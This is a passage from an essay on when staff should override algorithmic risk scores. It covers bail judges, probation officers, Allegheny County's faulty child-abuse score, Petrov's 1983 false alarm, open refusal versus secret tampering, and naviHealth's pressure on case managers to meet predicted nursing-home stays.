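The estimates depend on extending a line beyond much of the data. If an analyst instead assumes only the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. Angelova and colleagues therefore took a more cautious approach, extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and found that at least 87 percent did worse. They also considered whether the judges had a different goal, such as preventing serious crimes even if more defendants missed court dates. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

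Other courts have produced different results. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on risk scores in criminal justice, including a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American bail score. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation about 70 percent of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who had not seen it. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone did worse than unaided judges, because it recommended cash bail too often. Either this score was worse than the algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city, or these judges were better at their jobs than the judges there.

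### What the better judges did differently

The judges who did well overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so they did not succeed by deferring to it more. Angelova and colleagues found no clear link between judges' performance and their experience, sex, race, political affiliation or past work as a prosecutor. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, though with only 62 judges this could easily be an overestimate.

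The better judges did not make better use of the facts in the algorithm's formula, but the other things they considered helped them, while such things misled the weaker judges. Angelova and colleagues tested this with a model that predicted whom the judges would release from the formula's facts alone. Compared with the model's predicted releases, the better judges' actual releases led to lower misconduct rates and the weaker judges' to higher ones.

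Some of this private information was in the report that came with the score. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, which did predict it. In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford.

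The weaker judges also reacted to events that had almost no bearing on the case in front of them. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate dropped by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly moved. A different judge had usually released the arrested defendant.

The better judges' advantage may not have come entirely from predicting well. They set money bail less often and more often released people on conditions such as drug treatment or supervision. If treatment kept some defendants out of trouble, these judges chose a better response to the same risk, and the study would count that as better prediction.

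Judges who did better in the first half of their cases also tended to do better in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. This is an argument for giving judges with good records more discretion, but the estimates for most individual judges were too imprecise to identify reliably which judges those are.

### Probation officers and risk levels

Researchers have spent longer studying overrides of risk tools for convicted offenders. These statistical tools use points to sort people into risk levels, and officers can move someone up or down. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) reviewed 21 studies of eight such tools and compared how well the original levels and the officers' adjusted levels predicted reoffending.

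The usual measure is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the probability that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. A perfect tool has an AUC of 1, and chance gives 0.5. In studies that analysed overridden offenders separately, the average AUC was .674 before the override and .593 for the officers' adjusted levels, so the overrides removed nearly half of the tools' advantage over chance. The size of the loss is uncertain because the two confidence intervals just overlap (.638 to .711 and .540 to .646).

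The largest individual study, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), covers 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States, either on probation or after prison. The risk assessment tool scores 15 factors for a total of 0 to 18, which places each person in one of four risk levels. With a supervisor's approval, officers changed the level of 27,480 people (10.6 percent), and about 99 percent of these changes were upward. The table shows how many of these people were at each level before and after the override, and what share of them were arrested again within two years.

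| Risk level | People the tool put at this level | People at this level after the override | Arrested again, by the tool's level | Arrested again, by the officer's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12,766 | 175 | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 9,452 | 5,503 | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Moderate | 5,229 | 4,801 | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| High | 33 | 17,001 | 18.2% | 16.9% |

Apart from the 33 people at the top, the tool's levels separated low-risk people from high-risk ones. After the overrides, people at the two highest levels were equally likely to be arrested again, and the AUC fell from .67 to .56.

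Much of this fall had little to do with officers' judgement of individuals. Just over half of the changes were "policy overrides", which court rules allowed for certain kinds of people, mostly those convicted of sex offences. Officers moved 93 percent of that group to the highest level. The AUC for the group fell from .66 to .51, because the levels can't be used to rank people when nearly everyone has the same one. For the 13,228 overrides that officers made on their own judgement, the AUC fell only from .67 to .63.

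Cohen and colleagues report that overrides reduced accuracy on every measure of reoffending in a Canadian study, *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012). The study measured sexual reoffending separately, so its results count against one possible defence of the policy, that counting arrests of any kind is an unfair test because the policy was meant to prevent new sex offences, which are rare and grave.

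The AUC comparison has a more basic limitation. It covers only people whose level officers changed, so it can't test whether the people they moved up were more dangerous than others with the same score, as an officer claims when she raises someone's level. If officers raised all these people by exactly one level, their order would barely change, and so the AUC would barely change either, whether or not they were more dangerous than the tool suggested. When officers used their own judgement, they did mostly move people by one level, which helps explain why the AUC fell so little in those cases.

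An earlier federal study of 58,524 people, which Cohen and colleagues cite, found that people with overrides reoffended at about the same rate as others at their original risk level. The officers may therefore have seen extra danger that wasn't there. Or they may have been right, and the closer supervision that followed may have prevented new offences. This is another case of missing outcomes, since nobody knows what these people would have done under lighter supervision.

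Cohen and colleagues reject the idea that supervision explains the low arrest rates at the higher levels, and point out that the overall rate was 15.0 percent under both the original and the adjusted levels. But both rates cover the same 27,480 people, so they had to match whether or not supervision reduced arrests. Settling the matter would take a trial that varied supervision among people with similar scores.

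The evidence on officers' reasons is stronger. More than half of the reasons for discretionary overrides concerned things the tool had already measured. Officers cited substance abuse in a quarter of these overrides. The score already includes points for drug use, so an officer who raises someone's level because of it counts it twice. Officers may have thought the tool gave such problems too little weight, but the results don't support that view.

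A few of the reasons were unrelated to danger. For example, some officers raised the level of people who wore location monitors because monitoring takes more of an officer's time. Such an override can be a sensible way to plan work and still count as a mistake in a study of rearrests.

Cohen and colleagues would still keep overrides, but they want officers to use them sparingly. If officers could not change a level openly, they might enter false answers to get the score they wanted. An open override leaves the original score on file even when it makes the prediction worse, so researchers can compare that score with the level the officer chose.

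### The software fault in Allegheny County

The best evidence that staff can catch a bad score comes from an accident in Allegheny County. In August 2016, the county began showing a statistical risk score to the workers who take calls about suspected child abuse and neglect. The score runs from 1 to 20 and is based on the county's records on the people involved in a report. When the model put a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above, the screen showed a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

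The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros instead of real values. The scores workers saw were usually close to the correct ones, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared both versions with the workers' decisions up to the end of 2017. Nobody could have run this as an experiment, because it would have meant deliberately giving child-protection workers false scores.

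The workers' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the faulty scores on their screens. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60 percent for investigation when the correct score was higher, and around 30 percent otherwise. When the correct score called for a mandatory investigation, they were about equally likely to investigate regardless of the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

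Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only at the top of the scale, where workers investigated 66 percent of all reports with the mandatory label and 57 percent of those labelled by mistake. They overrode the other 43 percent of mistaken labels, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

The social workers who visited the families provide a partial check. Among investigated reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. This suggests that the hotline workers had found families who needed help. But nobody visited the families whose reports the hotline workers had closed, so wrongly closed reports went undetected.

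A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the model would have produced with the right data, so it isn't necessarily a wrong judgement about a child. A worker who never looked at the score would also appear to correct it, because her own reading of the records would tend to agree with a score correctly calculated from them. The workers didn't ignore the scores altogether, since after the tool arrived they investigated 71 percent of the reports that deserved a mandatory label, up from 58 percent of comparable reports before. But the study can't show how often a worker looked at a particular score, saw that it was wrong and rejected it.

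De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result partly to the workers' access to the original records, which still showed the correct information. The workers had also learned to assess reports before the score existed. Staff who join after such a tool is in place may never acquire that skill, and De-Arteaga and colleagues left open whether these staff would have caught the same errors.

### Why the results differ

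People can be good at noticing that a system has broken down and still be poor at improving on it when it works. The Allegheny score had gone wrong because it was missing facts that the workers could look up. The bail algorithm was working properly, so to beat it a judge had to weigh the evidence better than a formula fitted to past cases, or know something relevant that the formula left out.

Private information helps only if it predicts the outcome. The bail judges had some, but most used it badly. Angelova and colleagues report that the evidence from medicine is mixed. One study found that measurable differences between patients with an irregular heartbeat did not justify most of their doctors' departures from treatment guidelines. In another, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did, possibly because they knew more. Both studies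 concern fixed rules rather than risk scores, but doctors who depart from a guideline, like judges who depart from a score, do so because they think the case is different.

In hiring, the evidence favours the system. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who overrode recommendations more often made worse hires. If the managers had been using private information well, those who overrode most should have made better hires. Employers' data is also incomplete, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed.

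Staff may also be pursuing aims that the study doesn't measure, like the bakers who wanted full shelves at closing time. Bail decisions are unusually easy to evaluate because judges must by law consider only the risk of misconduct. When sentencing, judges may also consider blame and deterrence. In Virginia, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who departed from a sentencing score were influenced by age, employment and marriage, mostly towards leniency. Some of those judges may have thought certain offenders less deserving of prison, and later arrests wouldn't show that they were wrong. But Black offenders received longer sentences than the score alone would explain, and no legitimate aim of sentencing accounts for that.

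Arrests are an imperfect measure of offending because they depend on where the police patrol and what victims report. Missed court dates are recorded more reliably. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis using only missed court dates and got similar results, so police behaviour is unlikely to explain the judges' poor performance.

In criminal justice, overrides mostly lead to harsher treatment. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (2021) covered 40,539 people in Ontario. Officers overrode 15.4 percent of the assessments and raised the risk level in 94.1 percent of those cases. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Like the Colorado child-protection teams, these officers have more to fear from doing too little than from supervising someone too closely, because doing too little may end in a death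 and an inquiry.

Officers may raise many risk levels because they honestly believe that underestimating risk is the worse mistake. That wouldn't explain why the people they pick turn out to be no more dangerous than others with the same score. Harshness can't fully explain the worse predictions either. In a smaller Canadian study by Guay and Parent, summarised by Cohen and colleagues, officers lowered the level in 144 of 237 overrides, and the predictions still got worse.

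### Simple scores and newer AI models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simple risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most tools now used in criminal justice rest on older statistical methods. They found only one crime-risk system in real use that relied on advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board. The bail score and the federal tool add up points, and even the more elaborate Allegheny model used database records but no information from the call itself.

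An AI model that reads the whole file could take in the caller's account, the officer's notes and the new payslip. Staff would then have less information that the model lacked, and an override that made sense against a points table might make the decision worse. But such a model can also misread a document or leave out a fact, and a caseworker with the file in front of her could notice the error, as the Allegheny workers noticed what the zeros had hidden.

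Much would depend on whether she still opened the file. The Allegheny tool showed only a score, without reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that showing the facts behind the score might have exposed the fault sooner, but might also have led workers to trust the display and stop checking the original records. A fluent written recommendation carries the same risk, perhaps a greater one, because it looks as though somebody has already read the file.

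## When is an override or a refusal justified?

Most overrides of risk scores make predictions worse, but a caseworker is still justified in overriding a single fraud flag if she has a good reason based on information the model lacks. A payslip, for example, can show that one claimant is probably honest. A caseworker who thinks the whole model is unfair needs a different argument, because evidence about one claimant doesn't show that the office should stop using the score.

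### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a good override in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A sociologist has a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on facts such as his age and academic subject. The formula gives a probability of 0.90, but the sociologist then hears that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would then abandon the formula. It ignores broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred in the sociologist's sample. The sociologist doesn't need statistics on injured cinema-goers, because he knows how hard it is to get about with a broken leg.

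The example works because the fact is certain, the formula lacks it, and it almost settles the outcome. Few of the things staff notice about a case meet all three conditions. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), a review of research comparing clinicians with statistical formulas, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their bad corrections outnumber their good ones. They thought clinicians might gain an advantage by departing from it less often, but nobody had studied this adequately.

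A claimant's frank manner can feel like decisive evidence to a caseworker who already doubts the flag. She can use the benefits office's own figures to judge how strong a fact has to be before she acts on it.

### How strong the private information must be

With the office's harms of 3 for a wrongful suspension and 1 for a wrongful payment, the break-even probability of fraud is 0.75. The rest of the calculation is easier in odds. If p is the probability of fraud, the odds are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1, or three false claims for every honest one.

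A score of 0.90 is odds of 9 to 1. To justify paying the claim, the caseworker's private information has to bring the odds below 3 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the effect of that information:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence ÷ k

Here k is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claimant is honest, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Since 9 ÷ 3 = 3, she needs evidence that is more than three times as likely if the claimant is honest as if the claim is false.

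Suppose her evidence is a new payslip. Among claimants who score 0.90, 60 percent of the honest ones could produce one like it, as could 10 percent of the fraudulent ones, by forging it or leaving out a second job. Then k is 6, the odds of fraud fall to 1.5 to 1, and the probability falls to 0.60. The expected harm is 3 × 0.40 = 1.2 from suspending the claim and 0.60 from paying it. She should pay, even though the claim is still more likely to be fraudulent than honest.

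Out of 100 claims with that score, 90 are false and 10 are honest. Nine of the false claims and six of the honest ones come with a payslip. If she pays all fifteen, the nine wrongful payments count as 9 units of harm, while suspending the six honest claimants would have counted as 18. Most of her overrides turn out to be mistaken, and she was still right to make them. (Judging conduct by its results is a separate problem.)

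The higher the score, the stronger the evidence has to be.

| Fraud score | Odds of fraud | How many times as likely the evidence must be if the claimant is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 to 1 | More than 1.3 |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | More than 3 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | More than 6.3 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | More than 33 |

She needs only modest evidence to justify an override at 0.80, but at 0.99 the evidence must be nearly decisive, such as proof that the database has merged two people with the same name.

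Only evidence that the score does not already include can justify an override. If the model used the employer's income return and the payslip repeats it, the payslip adds almost nothing and k is close to 1. The federal probation officers who raised people's risk levels for drug use made this mistake, because the tool had already measured it.

The caseworker also has to count evidence against the claimant. If she asks for a payslip and the claimant can't produce one, the odds of fraud rise from 9:1 to about 20:1, because 90 percent of false claimants would have no payslip, compared with 40 percent of honest ones. If she treats a payslip as evidence of honesty but dismisses a missing one as bad luck, she will override too often.

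The calculation also assumes that the score is accurate. If only 80 percent of claims scoring 0.90 are false, the true odds are 4 to 1, and much weaker evidence is enough to justify an override. But a caseworker's impression that the scores run high is a poor substitute for checking past cases, because she never learns the truth about most of the claims she handles.

The best objection to this test is that the caseworker has to estimate k herself and may overrate her evidence. If she thinks k is 6 when it is really 2, the probability of fraud is 0.82, and she should have suspended the claim. Given how badly most bail judges used what they knew, an office could reasonably forbid overrides where staff seldom know anything that the model lacks. That would be a bad rule for an office that often receives documents after the model has run, because it would have to suspend the claims of people it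 could easily see were honest. A compromise is to require a margin for error. If caseworkers override a score of 0.90 only when they think k is at least 6, they can overrate their evidence by nearly double and still make the right choice.

Sometimes staff can check the facts before deciding. If a phone call to the employer would settle the matter by tomorrow, it's hard to justify either paying or suspending today.

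### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in command of the early-warning bunker near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors. Although the system was automated but not AI, Petrov faced the same problem as the caseworker, with far more at stake.

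In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that his screen that night showed the alert's reliability as "highest". But radar operators told him they had registered no missiles, and he was suspicious of how strong and clear the alert was, since it had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that the satellite system had entered service only that year. Petrov also reasoned that five missiles made no sense, because he understood that the United States would begin a war with a massive attack.

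His evidence was mixed. If American planners thought as he supposed, the small number of missiles was strong evidence of a fault. But the Soviet military also prepared for a strike on its leadership, which might have begun with only a few missiles. If the radar operators were watching the ground-based radars, their report was weaker evidence than it sounds, because even in a real attack their screens would have been empty for the first several minutes. Those radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which gave perhaps 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites were supposed to give about 30.

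A reliability rating of "highest" also differs from a fraud score of 0.90 because it rates the signal's quality and takes no account of how rare nuclear attacks are. The fraud model learns from past claims, so its score reflects how common fraud is. For example, if the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000, and a detector never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000, then an alarm is about ten times as likely to be false as real.

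Petrov was much less sure than that. He told the BBC he thought the odds were 50-50, and in an earlier interview in the Sun Journal he said he was "not even close to 100 percent" certain. At even odds, the decision depends on which mistake is worse. Confirming a false alarm might have started a nuclear war. Dismissing a real attack would have left Soviet leaders with some minutes less warning, but the extra minutes could not have saved the cities under attack, because the leaders could only retaliate. By this reasoning, Petrov's override was justified at 50-50, and would have been even if an attack had seemed more likely than not.

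The belief that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war is doubtful. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that Soviet leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, then waited for confirmation of the attack, usually nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before ordering a launch. Even then, retaliation was not automatic. The BBC calls a retaliatory strike almost certain in the political climate of 1983. Podvig's account is more detailed, though he admits that the surviving evidence is fragmentary. If he is right, confirming the alarm would have been less dangerous than people usually suppose. But even a small chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake is worse than losing a few minutes' warning.

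Accounts also differ on whether Petrov broke the rules. The BBC calls his decision a breach of his instructions, since the emergency protocol, which the Sun Journal says he wrote himself, required him to rely on the computer readouts. But Forden and colleagues say that his centre's job was to validate satellite warnings, which requires being free to reject them. He probably had the authority to decide, but based his decision on things the protocol told him to ignore.

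Petrov acted openly. In his interviews he describes telephoning his superiors to report a false alarm, and Podvig agrees that he reported his assessment, although Forden and colleagues write that he took no action. The general staff may already have known about the alert, since Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) says it had gone to their headquarters automatically. But Petrov reported the false alarm in a firm voice while privately thinking that the missiles might be real, so his superiors couldn't weigh that risk themselves. His defenders can reply that frightened leaders with only a few minutes to decide might have treated a "50-50" chance as an attack. That may be true, but he still took a risk on their behalf without telling them.

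The army later reprimanded Petrov for failing to keep his logbook properly that night. He had spent the crisis with an intercom in one hand and a telephone in the other. He believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat, and he told The Register (2013) that if the army had decorated him, someone would have had to take the blame for the faulty system. The reprimand may well have been a pretext. Still, he had a duty to keep a log whether or not the missiles were real, and one made at the time would have helped engineers work out what had gone wrong.

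### Objecting to the whole system

Petrov rejected one alarm without arguing that the Soviet Union should give up early warning. Suppose instead that a caseworker thinks the fraud model scores everyone in shared housing too high. It gives their claims 0.80, but she has seen figures suggesting that only 60 percent of them are false. If the figures are sound, the same arithmetic as before justifies her in openly overriding each of these flags. But the other 199 caseworkers will go on suspending people in shared housing unless she tells someone.

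In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman set out the practical argument for telling someone about a problem. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Managers learn that something is wrong when people leave, but they can learn what it is from a complaint. Loyal people are more likely to stay and complain, and managers take a complaint more seriously when the person could leave. A caseworker who sends her figures to the head of the office gives the engineers something to test, and they may also be able to show her that she has misread the figures.

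The best reply comes from Hirschman's own book, which discusses American officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the government. Their colleagues treated them as licensed dissenters, hearing them out but discounting what they said in advance. Letting them object eased everyone's conscience and changed little. An office does the same when it thanks its caseworker for her annual memo and files it away. This is a good argument for resigning or taking the complaint to an outside body, but a weaker one for tampering with the model, which would leave the managers knowing even less about the fault.

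The philosopher John Rawls gave a moral argument for openness in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. People who break the law this way appeal to their fellow citizens' sense of justice, which they can't do in secret. They show that they respect the law in general by accepting the penalty.

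Rawls distinguished civil disobedience from conscientious refusal, in which a person disobeys a direct order and the authorities know it, but she isn't necessarily trying to persuade anyone. If she hides her disobedience, he calls it conscientious evasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* describes a common view that places civil disobedience between legal protest on one side and conscientious refusal and more radical resistance on the other. In the benefits office, a caseworker who tells her supervisor that she won't suspend anyone based on this score is refusing, while the engineer who secretly deletes a data field is evading.

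An open refusal is easier to justify than tampering, because the supervisor can still give the file to someone else. The caseworker takes no part in what she thinks is wrong and leaves the decision with the people responsible for it. However, her colleagues have to handle her share of the flags, and claimants may wait longer for an answer. Her employer can also fairly ask why it should pay her for a job she will only partly do.

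Rawls was writing about citizens and laws. Breaking a workplace rule takes less justification, because most office procedures aren't laws and a private company's rules have no democratic authority. But an employee can resign far more easily than a citizen can leave a country. If she stays, takes her salary and secretly works against the job, her conduct is harder to justify than that of a citizen who breaks a law he never agreed to.

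### The defence of acting in secret

Candice Delmas, a philosopher at Northeastern University, argues that disobedience doesn't have to be open to be legitimate. According to Crooked Timber's *a superb new book on the duty of resistance* (2018), a review of her book, she thinks the usual theory took tactics that the American civil rights movement had chosen for practical reasons and turned them into moral principles. Many acts of resistance work only if they are secret. Northeastern University's *A Duty to Resist*, a summary of the book, gives illegal help for undocumented migrants as an example. According to the summary, principle alone doesn't justify breaking the law.

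The argument for acting covertly is strongest where openness would defeat the purpose. Suppose a registry clerk works for a government that deports people because of their religion. If she openly refuses to hand over their addresses, her superiors will give the files to another clerk, but if she quietly misfiles them, some families may escape. Few people would criticise her for acting without first persuading her superiors.

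HistPhil's *Uncivil Civil Society* (2021) argues that activists may not be trying to persuade anyone, and that no evidence shows their uncivil tactics harm the wider movement. It cites ACT UP, the campaign whose confrontations drew attention to the AIDS epidemic. But ACT UP's protests were very public, so its success is not evidence for secrecy. Delmas gives a closer example in Northeastern University Political Review's *All About Incivility* (2019), the militant suffragettes of the early twentieth century, who sometimes used covert tactics. But they could not vote, so they had much less access to lawful means of changing the law than a caseworker in a democracy usually has.

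Public officials have also worked secretly against their superiors. Rosemary O'Leary, a scholar of public administration, studied them in *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006) and called the practice "guerrilla government". These are career officials who oppose their superiors' wishes but, for tactical reasons, mostly keep quiet about it. In one of her cases, officials in Nevada worked behind the scenes with environmental groups to get water for drying wetlands. She found that they range from valuable public servants to people who do real damage, and she advises managers to expect this kind of dissent and listen to it.

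Her cases show that hidden resistance can serve the public, but not how often it does. Officials are more likely to talk about secretly saving a wetland than about secretly ruining a sound programme. The guerrillas' superiors also answered, through several layers, to elected politicians. An official who works around her superiors replaces their view of the public interest with her own, and voters can't remove her for it.

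Leaking differs from tampering with a system. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) argues that leaking secret government information can be justified, even in a democracy, on three conditions. The government must be hiding serious wrongdoing or a programme that the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker must first try lawful means, unless they would be useless, and must take serious precautions to limit the harm. Delmas defends such leaks partly because they better inform the public.

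A caseworker who leaks the office's own error rates for shared housing gives people facts they can argue about, but one who alters income figures corrupts the record. The registry clerk wants a corrupted record because she doesn't want that system to work for anyone. The caseworker usually wants the office to keep paying honest people and catching fraud, and it needs accurate files for both.

### What sincerity excuses

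A justified act is the right thing to do, while an excused act is wrong, but the person deserves less blame for it. Sincerity is mainly an excuse. The engineer who deletes a data field because he sincerely thinks it is unfair is a better person than the one who deletes it in revenge for a lost promotion, but either deletion affects tenants and taxpayers in the same way.

How far sincerity excuses her depends on how she came to her belief. If she checked the field against past cases, asked a colleague to look for mistakes and was still wrong, she made an honest error. If she relied on two upsetting cases and avoided anyone who might disagree, her sincerity counts for little, because she could have tested her belief and chose not to. Acting in secret makes this worse, since it hides her actions from the people most likely to correct her.

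Sincerity can't serve as a general permission either, because people can sincerely believe opposite things. One caseworker lowers incomes on the forms to protect families she thinks the model mistreats. Her colleague sincerely believes the model lets cheats through, and he raises incomes to catch them. Anyone who excuses her because she means well has to excuse him too. Delmas could reply that one of them is resisting a real injustice and the other is committing one. That may be so, but as long as both act in secret, each is the only judge of whether their own act resists an injustice or commits one.

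### Whether staff must try internal channels first

The condition that whistleblowers try lawful means first is justified because the people in charge may fix the problem, or the objector may discover she was mistaken. Either result is better than a breach of duty. Delmas cites Peter Buxtun, an employee of the US Public Health Service, who filed two official protests about the Tuskegee syphilis experiment before he leaked information about it to a newspaper. His protests had given his superiors a chance to stop the experiment.

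Using official channels can also be dangerous. Four employees of the US National Security Agency raised concerns only through lawful internal means. The FBI harassed them, and the Justice Department prosecuted one of them, Thomas Drake. An employee who has seen this happen to colleagues can reasonably conclude that another internal complaint would only identify her.

Delay also harms people. Suppose the office flags 500 shared-housing claims a month and 40 percent of them are honest. During a six-month internal review, it would suspend the claims of 1,200 honest people. But this doesn't yet justify tampering, because the caseworkers still have the power to override. They can pay these claims openly, give the real reason, and let their supervisors object. The case for covert action becomes serious only if the harm is grave, the office takes that power away or punishes people for using it,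 and outside bodies such as courts or regulators can't act in time. Even then, refusing openly or leaking the figures would usually do less damage than falsifying the files.

### Who decides what the system is for

Some disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. If an office counts a wrongful suspension as three times as bad as a wrongful payment, and a caseworker counts it as nine times as bad, she can override a flag without knowing anything the office doesn't. She may have the better moral argument, since going without money for food can harm a family more than an overpayment harms a ministry.

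Her employer still has a stronger claim to choose the number. In a public office, the authority to set it comes from the legislature, so a caseworker who substitutes her own figure overrules voters as well as her manager. Claimants also have an interest in equal treatment, and if each of the 200 caseworkers used their own weighting, whether a family got its money would depend on which caseworker opened its file. A company's authority over its goals comes from its owners and is narrower. Neither kind of employer can authorise staff to break the law, and nurses and doctors have professional duties that an employer can't cancel.

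This argument holds only if somebody with authority chose the number. A supplier's engineer may have set the threshold at 0.75 because it was the software's default, without anyone in the office knowing that it implied a ratio of three to one. In that case the caseworker isn't defying a democratic decision, because nobody made one. She still has no special right to make that decision herself, but she has a strong reason to ask in writing who set the threshold.

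## What happens when staff are pressed to follow the AI?

An employer can let staff override an AI assessment and still penalise them for doing so. The American company naviHealth, which manages care for health insurers, let its nurses and therapists ask for longer nursing-home stays than an algorithm predicted. It also measured them on how closely their patients' stays matched the predictions, and former employees say staff could lose their jobs for missing the target. The company denies that it used the algorithm to refuse care.

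Pressure can be much milder than this. Judges in Kentucky set money bail less often after the state added a recommendation to the risk score they already received, though they remained free to ignore the recommendation. Pressure may also lead some staff to undermine a system secretly, but there is less evidence for that.

### The naviHealth algorithm

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. When a patient leaves hospital for a nursing home to recover from a stroke or a broken hip, the insurer decides how long to keep paying. Many insurers gave this work to naviHealth, which used a statistical prediction tool called nH Predict. Staff entered the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. The software compared these with the records of 6 million earlier patients and estimated a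 length of stay and a discharge date.

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the medical news outlet STAT, investigated naviHealth through internal documents and interviews with former employees. They found that case managers ran the algorithm, collected the medical records and either pressed for more care or recommended that payment stop. A company physician then made the decision. A case manager who asked for more days was therefore objecting to the prediction, since only the physician could override it.

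Several former employees thought the algorithm was useful for understanding a patient's condition. They objected to how managers used it after UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020. They said the predicted discharge date changed from a guide to a target. Managers questioned staff who tried to go beyond that date, and asked whether those who repeatedly did so needed retraining.

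In 2021, staff in at least two states complained in internal messages that physicians were cutting off patients they had said should stay. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics. One employee wrote that they had explained such a case twice and the physician had still refused. When staff complained about one physician, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and told them to keep documenting their cases. A naviHealth manager later told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read every document.

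In a case that a nursing-home association reported to the Senate, the algorithm predicted discharge after 13.2 days for a patient who needed another 16 days of intravenous medicine. Medicare treats such medicine as skilled care, so the prescription bears directly on whether the insurer should pay. It is about as close as this work comes to Meehl's broken leg. A lawyer who helps Medicare patients warned that nobody could say whether the denials broke the law without knowing the details of each case. But a physician who hadn't read this patient's notes would have missed the best reason to depart from the prediction.

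A training document gave case managers an answer for nurses who said a patient wasn't safe to leave. The answer was that the prediction came from similar patients across the country, followed by the question, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company says it wanted to draw out evidence from nursing homes. The question is sensible to ask before overriding the prediction, as long as the person asking can act on a good answer.

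### A target of 1 percent

In 2022, according to the internal documents, naviHealth told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the days the algorithm predicted. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1 percent. The target applied to a case manager's total, so if the algorithm predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, their stays were meant to add up to less than 101.

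One case manager told Ross and Herman about a list of 27 patients, including a man whose predicted stay was 17 days. If all 27 had the same prediction, their predicted stays would total 459 days, and the target would allow fewer than five extra days for the whole group. One patient who needed 16 more days of intravenous medicine would use more than three times that allowance. The case manager could still meet the target if other patients left early. The 2023 total included patients who soon went back to hospital, so a patient who relapsed after five days would offset twelve extra days for other patients.

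A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1 percent figure used company-wide data. If the predictions are right on average but individual stays vary with a standard deviation of eight days, a case manager with 27 patients who made every decision correctly would still miss the target about 46 percent of the time by chance. Across 100,000 patients, the long and short stays would nearly cancel out. A 1 percent target is therefore a reasonable check on a whole company's predictions, but for one employee in one month it mostly measures luck. The documents nonetheless listed the target among an individual case manager's goals, and a staff presentation tracked case managers' results against it each month.

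Even the company-wide check stops working once staff aim for the predicted dates. Case managers will arrange for stays to end on those dates, so the algorithm will look accurate whether or not patients were ready to leave. If those patients' records later enter the database, the algorithm will also learn from the early discharges.

The company's documents are good evidence that the target existed, but the evidence that staff were threatened with discipline comes from former employees, most of whom spoke anonymously. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who gave her name, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late. She has an obvious grievance, and her case doesn't show that missing the target alone could get someone fired. But other case managers also described consequences for missing it, and the target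 they described appears in the company's documents.

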